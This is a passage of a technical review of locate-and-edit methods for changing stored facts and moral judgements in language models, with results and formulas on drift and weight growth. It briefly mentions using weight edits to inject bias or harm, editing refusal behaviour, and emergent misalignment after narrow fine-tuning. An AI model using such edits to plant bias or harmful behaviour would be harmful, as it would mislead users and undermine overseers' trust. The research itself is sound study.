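Huang and colleagues later used the same measures on 200 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, and again found less drift with MEMIT (0.43) than with AlphaEdit (0.62). These values are almost identical to those from 2,000 edits, which is odd because fewer edits should normally cause less drift. JNO had a divergence of 0.32 and kept the top prediction on 83.6% of prompts. Rejecting some edits helped, but a version that accepted every edit still had a divergence of only 0.37. In their separate test of 2,000 edits, JNO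 had the highest generalisation and an efficacy of 97.9%, less than a point below the best method. High edit success together with low drift is better evidence of a gain in efficiency than low drift alone.

### Change is not the same as harm

KL divergence and top-$k$ overlap count every change in the next-token predictions, including harmless ones. If the original model would start its answer with "MIT" and the edited one with "Massachusetts", top-1 overlap is zero even though the model has lost no facts. Liu and colleagues criticise exact match for penalising differences in wording, but their own measures have a similar problem. These measures are good for detecting that an edit has disturbed something, but finding out whether the model has lost a fact still requires checking its answers.

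The measures can also miss harm, because they use only the prediction at the question's last token. An answer can begin normally and go wrong a few words later, as when the edited model generated the claim that Stephen Curry won a championship with Toronto. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out longer continuations and alternative valid answers, but defend it as a practical compromise.

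They also acknowledge that the strength of MEMIT's penalty does not fully determine how well a model preserves other knowledge. The $\lambda$ sweep uses that strength as its standard, so a measure can track leakage perfectly without tracking the damage users would care about.

### Why perplexity can stay flat

Another common check for collateral change is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of each actual next token, so lower is better. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, wrote 1,000 facts into GPT-2 XL with MEMIT and measured perplexity on about 70,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose only from 17.80 to 17.90, so the average log-probability per token fell by less than 0.006.

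A plot in the same paper shows that the model's output distributions had nevertheless moved away from the originals. The paper doesn't specify which prompts the plot covers, so it may include intended changes. Liu and colleagues provide firmer evidence of collateral change. After 2,000 MEMIT edits to the same model, the top prediction had changed on 36.5% of neighbourhood prompts, which the edits should not have affected.

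Perplexity can fail to reveal collateral change because ordinary text seldom involves the facts closest to an edit, and because it depends only on the probability of the actual next word. It is better for detecting a general breakdown. Single ROME edits to GPT-2 XL raised perplexity to 44.51 on average, and one edit raised it above 21 million.

### Lower drift without a weaker edit

Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, claim that drift can be reduced without weakening the edit. KLOD fine-tunes the model by gradient descent, with no separate target value and no closed-form write, so it is not a locate-and-edit method. However, it changes only the second matrix of one MLP, the same kind of weights that ROME edits.

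Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of "Paris" and places no limit on what happens to the other words. KLOD minimises

$$\frac1{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\Big[\max\big(0,\,\ell(\alpha)-\ell(p_t)\big)+0.6\,D_{\text{KL}}(q_t^0\,\|\,q_t)\Big]+\frac{1.2}{|B|}\sum_{t\in B}D_{\text{KL}}(P_t^0\,\|\,P_t)$$

where $T$ is the set of positions at which the model predicts the new answer and $B$ contains the positions before it. The function $\ell(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds, $p_t$ is the probability of the correct new token, and a superscript 0 marks the unedited model. The first term stops pushing once $p_t$ reaches the threshold $\alpha$, normally 0.85. The last term keeps predictions within the prompt as they were.

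The middle term compares $q_t^0$ and $q_t$, the predictions before and after the edit, with the new answer removed and the rest rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the original probabilities are 0.6 for "Seattle", 0.3 for "Portland" and 0.1 for "Paris", and the edit changes them to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85. "Seattle" is still twice as likely as "Portland", so this term is zero. An ordinary KL penalty would be about 1.4 because it would penalize the edit itself.

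The table shows results for 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, with two other fine-tuning methods, LocFT-BF and OVERTONE, for comparison. Locality here is the share of predicted tokens on unrelated prompts that match the unedited model's predictions, so it is close to top-1 overlap.

| % | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 55.8 | 1.9 |
| OVERTONE | 58.1 | 1.8 |
| KLOD, $\alpha=0.85$ | 47.4 | 44.8 |
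| KLOD, $\alpha$ just below 1 | 62.4 | 19.5 |
| KLOD, $\alpha=0.85$, without either KL term | 61.7 | 2.0 |

At the normal threshold, KLOD has an efficacy of 99.7%, and its KL divergence at the answer positions of unrelated prompts is 1.1, compared with 10.1 for LocFT-BF. However, it generalises to paraphrases less well than either of the other two methods. The row with $\alpha$ just below 1 supports the claim better, because there KLOD scores higher than both methods on generalisation and locality.

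Raising KLOD's threshold improves generalisation by 15 points but lowers locality by 25 points, and Jeong and colleagues say that their method does not eliminate this trade-off. Without the two KL terms, the threshold does little to protect other facts.

The search for a target value could also leave the new answer out of its penalty. EVK-Align's penalty, for example, covers the full prediction, including the increase in "Paris" that the edit is meant to cause. Jeong and colleagues did not test their penalty in a locate-and-edit method, so it is unknown whether it would bring the same gain there.

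## How drift builds up over many edits

A single edit to a fact about the Space Needle barely changes the values stored for most other keys. But keeping a model up to date would take thousands of edits, and in sequential editing each edit starts from weights that the previous one changed. These small changes accumulate, and the weights often grow until the model stops working.

### How small changes add up

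After $T$ edits the matrix is $W_0 + \sum_i \Delta_i$, so the value for any key $k$ has moved by $\sum_i \Delta_i k$. Suppose each of 10,000 edits moves the value for the same unedited key by 1% of the edit's residual, and all the residuals have the same length. If the residuals all point the same way, the value moves by 100 residual lengths. If their directions are unrelated, the squared lengths of the shifts add up, and the value moves by about $0.01\times\sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$ residual length, which is still as far as a deliberate edit would move it.

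Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, write each update as $\Delta_i = r_ib_i^\top$, where $r_i$ is the residual and $b_i$ determines how strongly a key triggers it. The squared length of the total change at $k$ is then

$$\Big\|\sum_i\Delta_ik\Big\|^2=\sum_{i,j}(k^\top b_i)\,(r_i^\top r_j)\,(b_j^\top k)$$

Drift therefore builds up more slowly if fewer keys trigger each edit, or if the residuals are orthogonal. AlphaEdit's updates had much smaller $k^\top b_i$ for other edits' keys than MEMIT's did, but its efficacy still fell as edits accumulated, gradually at first, then steeply once the accumulated noise passed a certain level.

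When earlier edits have already shifted the value for a new key unusually far, DeltaEdit restricts its search for the residual to the directions those edits have used least. After 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was the top prediction for 93.9% of edits with DeltaEdit, compared with 77.1% with AlphaEdit. Specificity under the same strict scoring was 34.2%, compared with 17.6%. This approach is limited because value vectors with 4,096 entries can point in at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions.

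Editing a fact also corrects whatever earlier edits leaked onto its key, because the new edit starts from the current value. After that, only later edits can disturb the fact. Facts that are never edited don't get this correction.

### Why the weights grow

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*, derived how one edit changes the size of the matrix. For ROME's update with the identity in place of the covariance,

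$$\|W_n\|^2=\|W_{n-1}\|^2+\frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2-\|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

where $\|W\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The update changes the matrix's output along one key direction only, so the matrix grows exactly when the new value is longer than the old one. The same formula holds with the covariance if the keys and weights are whitened.

In Llama 3 and GPT-J, the current and target values both got longer as the weights grew, but the target values lengthened faster. This creates a feedback loop in which larger weights lead to longer target values, which enlarge the weights further. The search probably contributes, since it starts from the current value and the norm cap allows a longer change when the starting vector is longer. If the measured trends continue, each edit multiplies the squared norm by a factor slightly above 1, so the norm grows exponentially. The paper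 presents this as a formal proof, but it depends on those measured trends. The logarithm of the norm did rise in nearly a straight line.

In 2025, Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The norms of the edited matrices grew more than tenfold with MEMIT and about twofold with AlphaEdit, while the matrices in neighbouring layers stayed the same.

Gupta and colleagues argue that growth in the length of a layer's output vectors helps edits succeed. Every layer adds vectors to the hidden state, so a layer that produces longer ones has more influence on the answer. In the unedited model, the MLP in layer 8 supplied about 1% of the total length of these vectors. After the edits, it supplied 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT, and MEMIT's five edited layers together supplied 85%. They call this "importance hacking" because the edited layers can override information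 from the rest of the model.

The measurements are good evidence that the edited layers come to dominate. They are weaker evidence that edits succeed because of this, since limiting the growth made edits more successful. The limit is an extra term in MEMIT's objective, $\lambda_n\|\hat W - W\|^2$, which changes the update to

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\left(\lambda C + K_1K_1^\top + \lambda_n I\right)^{-1}$$

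Adding $\lambda_n I$ caps the inverse at $1/\lambda_n$ in every direction, including the rare ones that $C^{-1}$ magnifies. The ENCORE method combines this constraint with early stopping. The table shows results for Llama 3 after 10,000 edits. Entropy measures how varied the model's generated text is, and low entropy means the text is repetitive.

| CounterFact | Efficacy, % | Generalisation, % | Specificity, % | Entropy |
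|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 373 |
| With early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 561 |
| With norm constraint | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 367 |
| ENCORE | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 524 |

The norm constraint accounts for most of the gain in editing scores, but on its own it left the model's text as repetitive as before, so controlling the norm is not enough to keep edits from damaging the model. The constraint helped AlphaEdit and EMMET much less, which makes sense for AlphaEdit because it already penalises the size of each update.

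### Bounds on the growth

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, published by Liu and colleagues in November 2026, is a more general analysis that compares methods by how they treat past edits. History-agnostic methods, such as MEMIT applied repeatedly, ignore past edits. History-regularised methods, such as AlphaEdit, add the keys of past edits to the penalty so that a new edit disturbs those edits less. Batch-equivalent methods give the same weights after every edit as solving for all the edits so far at once.

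| Method | Upper bound on $\lVert W_t\rVert$ after $t$ edits | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | $\lVert W_0\rVert + \frac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,t$ | Linear |
| History-regularised | $\lVert W_0\rVert + \frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}(1+\log t)$ | Logarithmic |
| Batch-equivalent | $\lVert W_0\rVert + \frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}$ | Constant |

$C_k$ is the maximum length of a key, $C_r$ is the maximum length of a residual, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^\top$, the matrix built from the pretrained keys. The constant $\alpha$ is a lower bound on how much the keys extend in each direction, on average.

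The linear bound holds because each update has a maximum size that doesn't depend on $t$. If the penalty includes past keys, the matrix to be inverted grows with every edit, so the size of update $s$ is at most $C_rC_k/(\alpha s)$. Over $t$ edits, these limits add up to $C_rC_k/\alpha$ times $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1t$, which grows like $\log t$. In the batch solution, the number of residuals and the matrix to be inverted both grow in proportion to $t$, so the bound doesn't depend on $t$.

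The paper illustrates this with a memory that stores a single number. Every key is 1, the pretrained penalty is 1 and every residual is $r$. After 10,000 edits, the weight has changed by $5{,}000r$ if the method ignores past edits, by about $8.8r$ if it is history-regularised, and by just under $r$ if it is batch-equivalent.

This example is less realistic than it looks, because it keeps the residual at $r$ however far earlier edits have moved the value. If the target were fixed, the residual would shrink towards zero and even the history-agnostic weight would settle. Runaway growth occurs only if the targets keep moving further away, as they did in the measurements of lengthening value vectors.

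The same point explains why one analysis gives linear growth and the other exponential. The linear bound assumes that residuals have a fixed maximum length. If residuals instead grow in proportion to the weights, so does each update, and growth becomes exponential. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that $C_k$ and $C_r$ can increase with the weights when a model is near collapse, so the bounds are least informative in the situation where they are most needed.

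The condition on $\alpha$ is also hard to meet in practice. Keys in Llama 3 8B have 14,336 entries, so 10,000 edited keys cannot cover every direction. The logarithmic and constant bounds therefore apply only after more edits than the experiments make. Without this condition, a similar argument only shows that the batch-equivalent change grows no faster than $\sqrt t$.

The observed ranking nevertheless matched the theory. When edits were made one at a time, history-agnostic methods usually failed after a few hundred, while history-regularised ones lasted for thousands. For history-regularised MEMIT, the norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as accuracy on a sentiment test fell sharply. The norm often dropped from one edit to the next, especially in GPT-J, whereas Gupta and colleagues had found that it rose at every step. A drop can happen whenever a new value is shorter than the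 old one.

### Matching the batch solution one edit at a time

MEMIT's batch update depends on the edits only through two sums, one of $k_ik_i^\top$ and one of $r_ik_i^\top$. A new edit adds one term to each, so the method can keep the sums and discard the individual edits. This gives the update

$$\Delta_{j+1}=\Delta_j+\left(r_{j+1}-\Delta_jk_{j+1}\right)k_{j+1}^\top A_{j+1}^{-1},\qquad A_{j+1}=\lambda C+\sum_{i=1}^{j+1}k_ik_i^\top$$

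where $\Delta_j$ is the total change after $j$ edits and $r_{j+1}$ is the new residual, measured from the original weights. Earlier edits have already moved the value for the new key by $\Delta_jk_{j+1}$, so the update subtracts that amount and writes only what is missing.

The history-regularised rule in the paper leaves out this subtraction, but ordinary sequential editing has the same effect because it measures its residual from the current weights. With identical keys and targets, a history-regularised method that measures its residual this way would also reproduce the batch solution. Its disadvantage would then have to come from taking keys and targets from a model that has already drifted.

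Liu and colleagues also tested MEMIT's usual scheme of spreading an edit across layers, where exact equivalence no longer holds because changing one layer changes the keys in the next. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, targets from the original model gave 89.7% success, targets from the updated model gave 93.8%, and the ordinary batch method gave 92.1%. Recomputing targets on an edited model is therefore not always harmful, and it remains somewhat unclear why the batch-equivalent method has an advantage.

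Rounding errors also accumulate. In the single-layer formulation, which treats each layer independently, the fastest implementation updates both the inverse matrix and the weights step by step. Its success rate after 10,000 edits was 81.2%, compared with 91.3% for the batch solution. Recomputing the inverse each time raised the rate to 88.2%, and only recomputing the whole change from the original weights matched the batch result. The paper's main reported running time, 9 hours for 10,000 edits compared with 15 to 28 hours for other methods, is for the fastest version, which was also the least accurate.

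The next table shows how the accurate version performed on Qwen3-8B as edits accumulated. Success and generalisation require the new answer to be the model's top prediction.

| CounterFact edits | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, % | 98.8 | 95.7 | 91.3 |
| Generalisation, % | 54.4 | 51.6 | 49.0 |
| Locality, % | 11.3 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| MMLU, % | 72.5 | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| Weight norm, layer 4 | 170 | 193 | 212 |
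| Weight norm, layer 8 | 191 | 202 | 214 |

The model kept most of its edits and nearly all of its general knowledge. The layer 4 norm still grew by 25% between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, although the growth was slowing. The weights can therefore change even when the upper bound is constant.

The locality scores are very low, mainly because of how the test works. It counts an unrelated prompt as preserved only if the model's top prediction is the "original" answer. If that meant the unedited model's answer, a method that left the model unchanged would score 100%. In the same paper, GRACE and SERAC store edits outside the original weights, yet they score only 21.6% on Llama 3. SERAC's edits never succeeded, so its score should be close to that of the unedited model. The "original" answer must therefore come from the dataset, and the model seldom ranks it first even before editing.

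On Llama 3, a batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored 20.8% after 10,000 edits, close to that ceiling. The paper gives no unedited score for Qwen3-8B, so the damage from the first 1,000 edits is unknown. In the later fall from 11.3% to 8.8%, the model lost more than a fifth of the correct answers it still had.

### Corrections applied after each edit

Another approach is to compute an edit as usual and then trim the weight change before applying it. Four methods do this in different ways:

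- RECT sets the smallest entries of the change to zero.
- PRUNE limits the growth of the matrix's condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that it can stretch a vector.
- AdaEdit breaks the change into rank-one components and drops the weakest.
- SPHERE removes the parts of the change that lie along the main directions of the original weights.

Liu and colleagues applied all four corrections to AlphaEdit in Llama 3, at strengths from no correction to full cancellation of the edit. The corrections delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits in the history-agnostic version, while adding past keys to the penalty kept the model working for thousands. Stronger corrections improved locality in the history-regularised version but lowered edit success, and again delayed failure only slightly.

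This fits the theory, because trimming can make each update smaller without changing how the updates accumulate. If every update is shortened by the same fraction, growth is slower but still linear. However, the theory only shows that the corrections cannot worsen the upper bound, so the evidence that they help so little comes from the experiments.

The benefit also varies by model. After 3,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, Cao and colleagues found that the new answer was the top prediction for 56.8% of edits with RECT, compared with 25.7% for MEMIT and 7.9% for PRUNE. In Llama 3, the figure was zero for all three methods.

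### Rescaling the value vectors

Norm-anchor scaling targets the feedback loop between weights and values. Before the main run, Liu and colleagues, the group behind *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*, make 1,000 trial edits on the unedited model and record the average squared length $a$ of the target values. During the run, they rescale every new target to that length:

$$v_{\text{new}}\leftarrow \hat v_{\text{new}}\,\frac{\sqrt a}{\|\hat v_{\text{new}}\|}$$

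where $\hat v_{\text{new}}$ is the target that the usual search finds. The direction stays the same. Once the weights are large enough for old values to be longer than $\sqrt a$, an edit shrinks the matrix instead of enlarging it, so the norm levels off.

They defined collapse as the first checkpoint at which the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity was below 60. In Llama 3, scaling delayed collapse from 400 to 1,500 edits for MEMIT and PRUNE, and from 400 to 1,400 for RECT. AlphaEdit collapsed at 4,000 edits without scaling, but did not collapse with it in the full run of 20,877 edits. Scaling therefore works best when combined with protection for past edits. MEMIT still collapsed early with scaling, even though its norm grew much less, which suggests that norm growth is not the only cause of collapse.

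ENCORE penalises large weight changes during the write, so it may leave part of the target unwritten. Norm-anchor scaling instead changes the target before the write and doesn't alter the write itself. It gives every edit the same target length, whether or not the edit needs it. Liu and colleagues suggest that adapting the length to each edit might work better.

### Lifelong normalisation

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied a different family of editors, including UltraEdit and RLEdit, that remain stable for tens of thousands of edits. These methods do not search for a target value. They compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the MLP's output, which gives the direction in which to change the value, and normalise each entry using all edits so far:

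$$\tilde g = \frac{g-m}{\sigma}$$

Here $m$ is the running mean and $\sigma$ the running standard deviation. A least-squares step with a penalty on update size then turns the normalised gradients into a weight change. Subtracting the mean removes the average direction of the edits, which matters because changes in a shared direction accumulate fastest, as in the example of 100 residual lengths.

Ma and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, each update has a limited expected size and updates for unrelated edits become nearly orthogonal. The total change therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of updates, whereas limited size alone would still allow linear growth. In experiments with 20,000 edits, consecutive updates were nearly orthogonal. Edits in the second half of a sequence succeeded more often when the model had already gone through the first half, because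 a longer history gives better estimates of $m$ and $\sigma$.

One of the proof's assumptions is that the true distribution of gradients changes less and less as editing continues, which is close to the stability the proof is meant to establish. To check this, the researchers measured how much their running estimates changed between steps. This is weak evidence for the assumption, because a running average changes less as it covers more data, even if the new data keep shifting.

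In the paper's ablation, removing normalisation lowered efficacy after 20,000 edits to Mistral 7B from 78.9% to 39.1%, which the paper calls a dramatic collapse. But the unedited model also scored 39.1%, and its generalisation and specificity were almost identical too, so the updates had apparently become too small to change anything. The ablation therefore shows that these edits need normalisation to work, but it doesn't show that normalisation prevents drift.

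Ma and colleagues used this analysis to build StableEdit, which adds warm-up edits and replaces the entry-by-entry scaling with full whitening. Its efficacy in Llama 3 was 72.4% after 500,000 edits, about 25 times as many as in the longest test of norm-anchor scaling.

### Stable norms and individual concepts

A weight norm is one number for a matrix with tens of millions of entries, so it can stay the same while particular values change completely. Suppose a matrix maps the key $(1,0)$ to the value $(3,0)$ and the key $(0,1)$ to $(0,3)$. Swapping the two values gives both keys the wrong value, but the norm is $\sqrt{18}$ before and after.

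Measuring the distance from the original weights would reveal the swap. Liu and colleagues report both this distance and the total leakage onto sampled pretrained keys, and the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT had the lowest of both. But total leakage, like the average that ROME minimises, can be low even when the damage is concentrated on a few keys, and related concepts are the most likely to be affected.

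After the full run on Llama 3 with norm-anchor scaling, the norm was under control and efficacy was 98.0%, but specificity had fallen from 89.8% to 60.4%. The model preferred the edited answer to the correct one on nearly four in ten neighbourhood prompts. None of the long-run scores above covers the edited subject's other relations, where single ROME edits do most of their damage.

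## Edits to behaviour and moral judgement

Some researchers use locate-and-edit methods to change a model's behaviour or moral judgements rather than the facts it has stored. These edits change the weights in the same way as factual edits, but it is much harder to say which of their wider effects count as drift.

### What replaces the subject, relation and object

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) call this approach Behavior Editing in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*. They keep the triple from factual editing, but the subject is either a scenario, with the model's action as the object, or an action, with a moral verdict as the object. Ripa and Davies (2026) also edit moral verdicts in *CounterMoral*.

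| Target | Subject | Relation | Old object | New object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The Space Needle | is in downtown | Seattle | Paris |
| Action | Discussing a group project | how the model would behave | exaggerates its own part | gives teammates credit |
| Judgement | Confessing to a mistake | demonstrates | accountability | self-incrimination |

Ripa and Davies read the key at the last token of the action phrase, such as "exam" in "Cheating on an exam". The model has processed the whole phrase by then, so the key can reflect the action and not just the word "exam". But while the Space Needle has one usual name, people can describe cheating in many ways, and each wording may produce a different key.

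ROME's probe for essence drift, "[subject] is a", also works less well here. The likely continuations of "Cheating on an exam is a" include "crime" and "violation", which are judgements. An edit to the judgement should change these continuations, so the penalty would work against the edit, as it does when an edit changes Pierre Curie's field. If the subject is a scenario, the phrase may not make sense. A better probe would test facts that the edit should leave unchanged, such as whether cheating breaks the exam rules.

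### Stored values and human values

In locate-and-edit methods, a value vector is what a matrix returns for one key. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, use the same term for a direction that represents a human value such as security. To find it, they train a linear classifier to separate the model's hidden states for texts that express the value from those for texts that express its opposite. The value vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Their method, ConVA, adds a multiple of this vector to the hidden states while the model runs. Unlike a stored value, which depends on the key, this direction is the same for every prompt.

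In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) study how a model's stated positions shift during training. They asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration, and classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning Llama 3 3B on real chat conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of the shift came in the first tenth of training. Later training on human preferences usually changed little. These shifts come from ordinary training and may be intended, so they are not drift in the sense used for edits.

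### Behavior Editing

Huang and colleagues built BehaviorBench, a benchmark of 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets, ranging from everyday social norms to dilemmas with no clear answer. They edited nine open models with ROME, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which only adds an instruction to the prompt. They also tried in-context editing on 20 proprietary models, whose weights they could not change.

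ROME and fine-tuning reliably produced the target action or verdict, while in-context editing gave mixed results. After a single edit, the model's moral accuracy on other scenarios, measured as the share of answers that matched the dataset's labels, shifted at all three levels of difficulty. In a separate comparison of edit success by type of ethics, scenarios about justice and virtue were the easiest to edit and those about duty were the hardest. The same methods can also be used to cause harm. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* that inserting one biased sentence can make a model less fair overall.

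General ability hardly changed in Llama 3 8B. The table gives averages over five ROME edits towards better behaviour.

| Accuracy, % | BoolQ | Natural Questions | GSM8K | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 62.2 | 33.0 | 99.6 | 85.2 |
| After ROME | 61.0 | 33.1 | 99.4 | 84.5 |

Two of these tests are weak checks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the unedited model did no better than it would by always answering "yes", which is correct about 62% of the time. The score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, is implausibly high for a small 2024 model told to reply with only a number, so the scoring may have been too lenient to reveal a loss. The other two tests, on general knowledge and on whether one sentence follows from another, are better evidence that a single edit does little general damage.

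The change in moral accuracy is also hard to interpret. The datasets have balanced labels, so a model that judged every action morally wrong would score about 50%. An edit could lower accuracy just by making one verdict more likely in every scenario. Huang and colleagues measured only outputs, not how far the edit moved the model's internal vectors for other scenarios.

### CounterMoral

Ripa and Davies used GPT-4 to write 1,200 edits, 300 for each of four ethical theories: deontology, care ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism. Each edit replaces a common judgement with an unusual one, so that cheating on an exam shows "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new judgement. All the methods made one edit at a time except MEMIT, which made 300 at once. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training small added matrices, and IKE changes only the prompt.

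| New judgement given, % | Original wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63 | 16 | 18 |
| ROME | 100 | 27 | 79 |
| MEMIT | 93 | 26 | 80 |
| IKE | 100 | 81 | 57 |
| LoRA | 100 | 86 | 93 |

The results for ROME and MEMIT are what one would expect if the edit depends on the key. Changing "demonstrates" to "showcases" doesn't change the action phrase or its key, so the model still retrieves the new value. Changing "cheating" to "bending the rules during an exam" produces a different key, and the edit usually fails. On a smaller set of 120 edits, ROME's edits carried over to reworded actions 47% of the time in Llama-2-7B and 30% in GPT-2 XL, so the problem was smaller in the larger model but still serious.

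Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA did better because models spread moral reasoning over more of their weights than they do factual knowledge. A simpler explanation is that ROME's key is tied to one token position and LoRA's training is not. ROME might do just as badly on facts if a test replaced the subject's name with a description.

Effects on related judgements were measured with ten prompts per edit about other actions that still deserve the old judgement. The average change in probability after ROME was only 0.0004, but this is weak evidence that those judgements were preserved. If "accountability" starts with a probability of 0.001, a drop to zero changes the score by only 0.001. In care ethics, the unedited model gave the old judgements barely more probability than the new ones, and every method scored 0.0000, even plain fine-tuning. In utilitarianism, where that difference was clearest,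 ROME's score was higher, at 0.0013.

The benchmark has no questions about other properties of the edited action, such as whether cheating is against the rules, although those properties share the edited key. Ripa and Davies measured only outputs and did not test general ability or fluency.

### Editing a general disposition

A refusal policy or a person's way of judging applies to far more cases than a single verdict does. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, adapted AlphaEdit to make Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse harmful requests. They took keys from harmful prompts and values from the model's activations during refusals. The keys to be protected came from harmless prompts. The average refusal rate rose from 49.9% to 50.3%. A similar attempt to make Llama 3 8B more truthful also had almost no effect.

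Sun and colleagues blame AlphaEdit's null-space constraint, but their experiment doesn't isolate its effect. They edited a single MLP, though in other tests they found that refusal and truthfulness depend more on attention than on MLPs. They also copied the values from existing refusals instead of searching for them the way ROME does.

AlphaEdit had more success with expert judgements. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used it to edit Llama 3.1 8B to score business proposals as each of nine experts would. Exact agreement rose from 17.9% to 27.9%. Adding an expert's stated criteria to the edit lowered agreement for seven of the nine, perhaps because people cannot fully describe how they judge. Lin and colleagues conclude that editing works less well when an expert's judgements are far from the model's original behaviour. Their results fit this poorly, since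 agreement rose from 2.3% to 23.3% for the most distant expert and did not change for the closest.

### Changing when a promise gives way

Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, tested whether an edit can change some moral choices and leave specified others alone. Ji used small networks trained on invented dilemmas, not general language models, and changed their weights directly instead of using a method like ROME. In each dilemma, a group chooses between two workshops. One helps more people, but the group may have promised to run the other.

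In the main experiment, the model reads a description of each workshop and infers the number of people, $n$, and the type of promise, $p$. It then gives the workshop a score of

$$n + w_p$$

and picks the higher score. Training set the weight $w_p$ to about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge. The test workshops differed by at most six people, so the promise should always win. Ji changed the weights to 2.5 and 4.5. An ordinary promise to help three people then scores 5.5, which beats an unpromised workshop for five but loses to one for six.

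The table shows averages over six training runs. A choice counts only if the model makes it with the options in both orders. For comparison, Ji also made the model recommend whichever option it gave as its answer to the factual question "Which option helps more people?"

| % of dilemmas | Ordinary promise kept, gap 1–2 | Larger group chosen, gap 3–6 | Formal pledge kept, gap 1–4 | Larger group chosen, gap 5–6 |
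|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 91.7 | 8.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Both weights edited | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| Copying the factual answer | 0.0 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 83.3 |

The edit and the shortcut look identical on the choices that should change, but they differ on the choices that should stay the same, where the shortcut breaks most promises.

Ji changed only the final scoring step, so the model's reading of the dilemma could not drift. Its accuracy on factual questions therefore stayed at 98.6% for promises and 95.4% for numbers. The remaining errors on formal pledges came from misreading a room number as a number of people. Ji did not test wider abilities, which these networks hardly have, or compare internal representations before and after the edit.

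The result is a good demonstration of how to test a moral edit, but it is weak evidence about language models because Ji knew which two numbers controlled the trade-off. Nobody has identified such a pair in a general model.

### Neuron-level value alignment

Other methods change a model's moral leanings only while it runs. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) weaken an internal path that favours a competing ethical framework. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes NeVA, which acts on individual MLP neurons. Like ConVA, NeVA uses a classifier to find a direction for a human value. It then picks the roughly 3% of neurons in the middle layers whose outgoing weights point most strongly along or against that direction. At a typical setting, it multiplies each chosen neuron's activation by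 1.9 or 0.1, whichever pushes towards the value. The weights stay the same, so turning NeVA off restores the model's original behaviour.

In Llama 3 8B, NeVA raised the share of replies that favoured achievement from 6% to 52%, compared with 28% for ConVA. With NeVA, the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 65.7% to 64.1%, averaged over interventions for ten human values.

Yang and colleagues also measured "value leakage", which happens when steering towards one human value strengthens another. This is a change in replies, unlike the leakage between keys in a weight matrix. For steering towards value $i$, the leakage into value $j$ is

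$$\frac{\max(\Delta S_{i\to j},\,0)}{\text{Gain}_j}$$

where $\Delta S_{i\to j}$ is the change in how often replies favour $j$, and $\text{Gain}_j$ is the increase from steering towards $j$ directly. If steering towards achievement raises power by 10 points, and steering towards power raises it by 50, the ratio is 0.2. The average was 0.673 for ConVA and 0.402 for NeVA.

Some of NeVA's advantage may come from the ratio's denominator. NeVA steers more strongly than ConVA, so the same 10-point spillover gives it a lower ratio. The measure also ignores cases where steering weakens another value, but it is still useful for comparing side effects relative to the amount of control.

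Most of NeVA's remaining leakage was between values that psychologists group together. Yang and colleagues doubt any method could remove it completely, because human values are related.

### Damage or generalisation?

Huang and colleagues say their goal is to produce the new behaviour on the edited inputs while leaving the model's output on every other input unchanged. By that standard, the broad shift in moral accuracy is an unwanted side effect, but they present it as a useful result that Behavior Editing can achieve.

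There are good reasons to want a behavioural edit to have broad effects. Someone who edits a model to give teammates credit for a group project probably also wants it to be honest about a job application. An edit that worked in only one scenario would be almost useless. Ripple effects can still be unwanted, but a behavioural edit may have far more wanted ones than a factual edit, and people disagree about which effects are wanted.

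Broad change is not enough to show that a model has learned the intended principle, because the model may have generalised in a way that most developers would not want. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that misbehave on a wide range of questions after fine-tuning on a narrow task. The fine-tuning shifted the models' activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on the unrelated questions.

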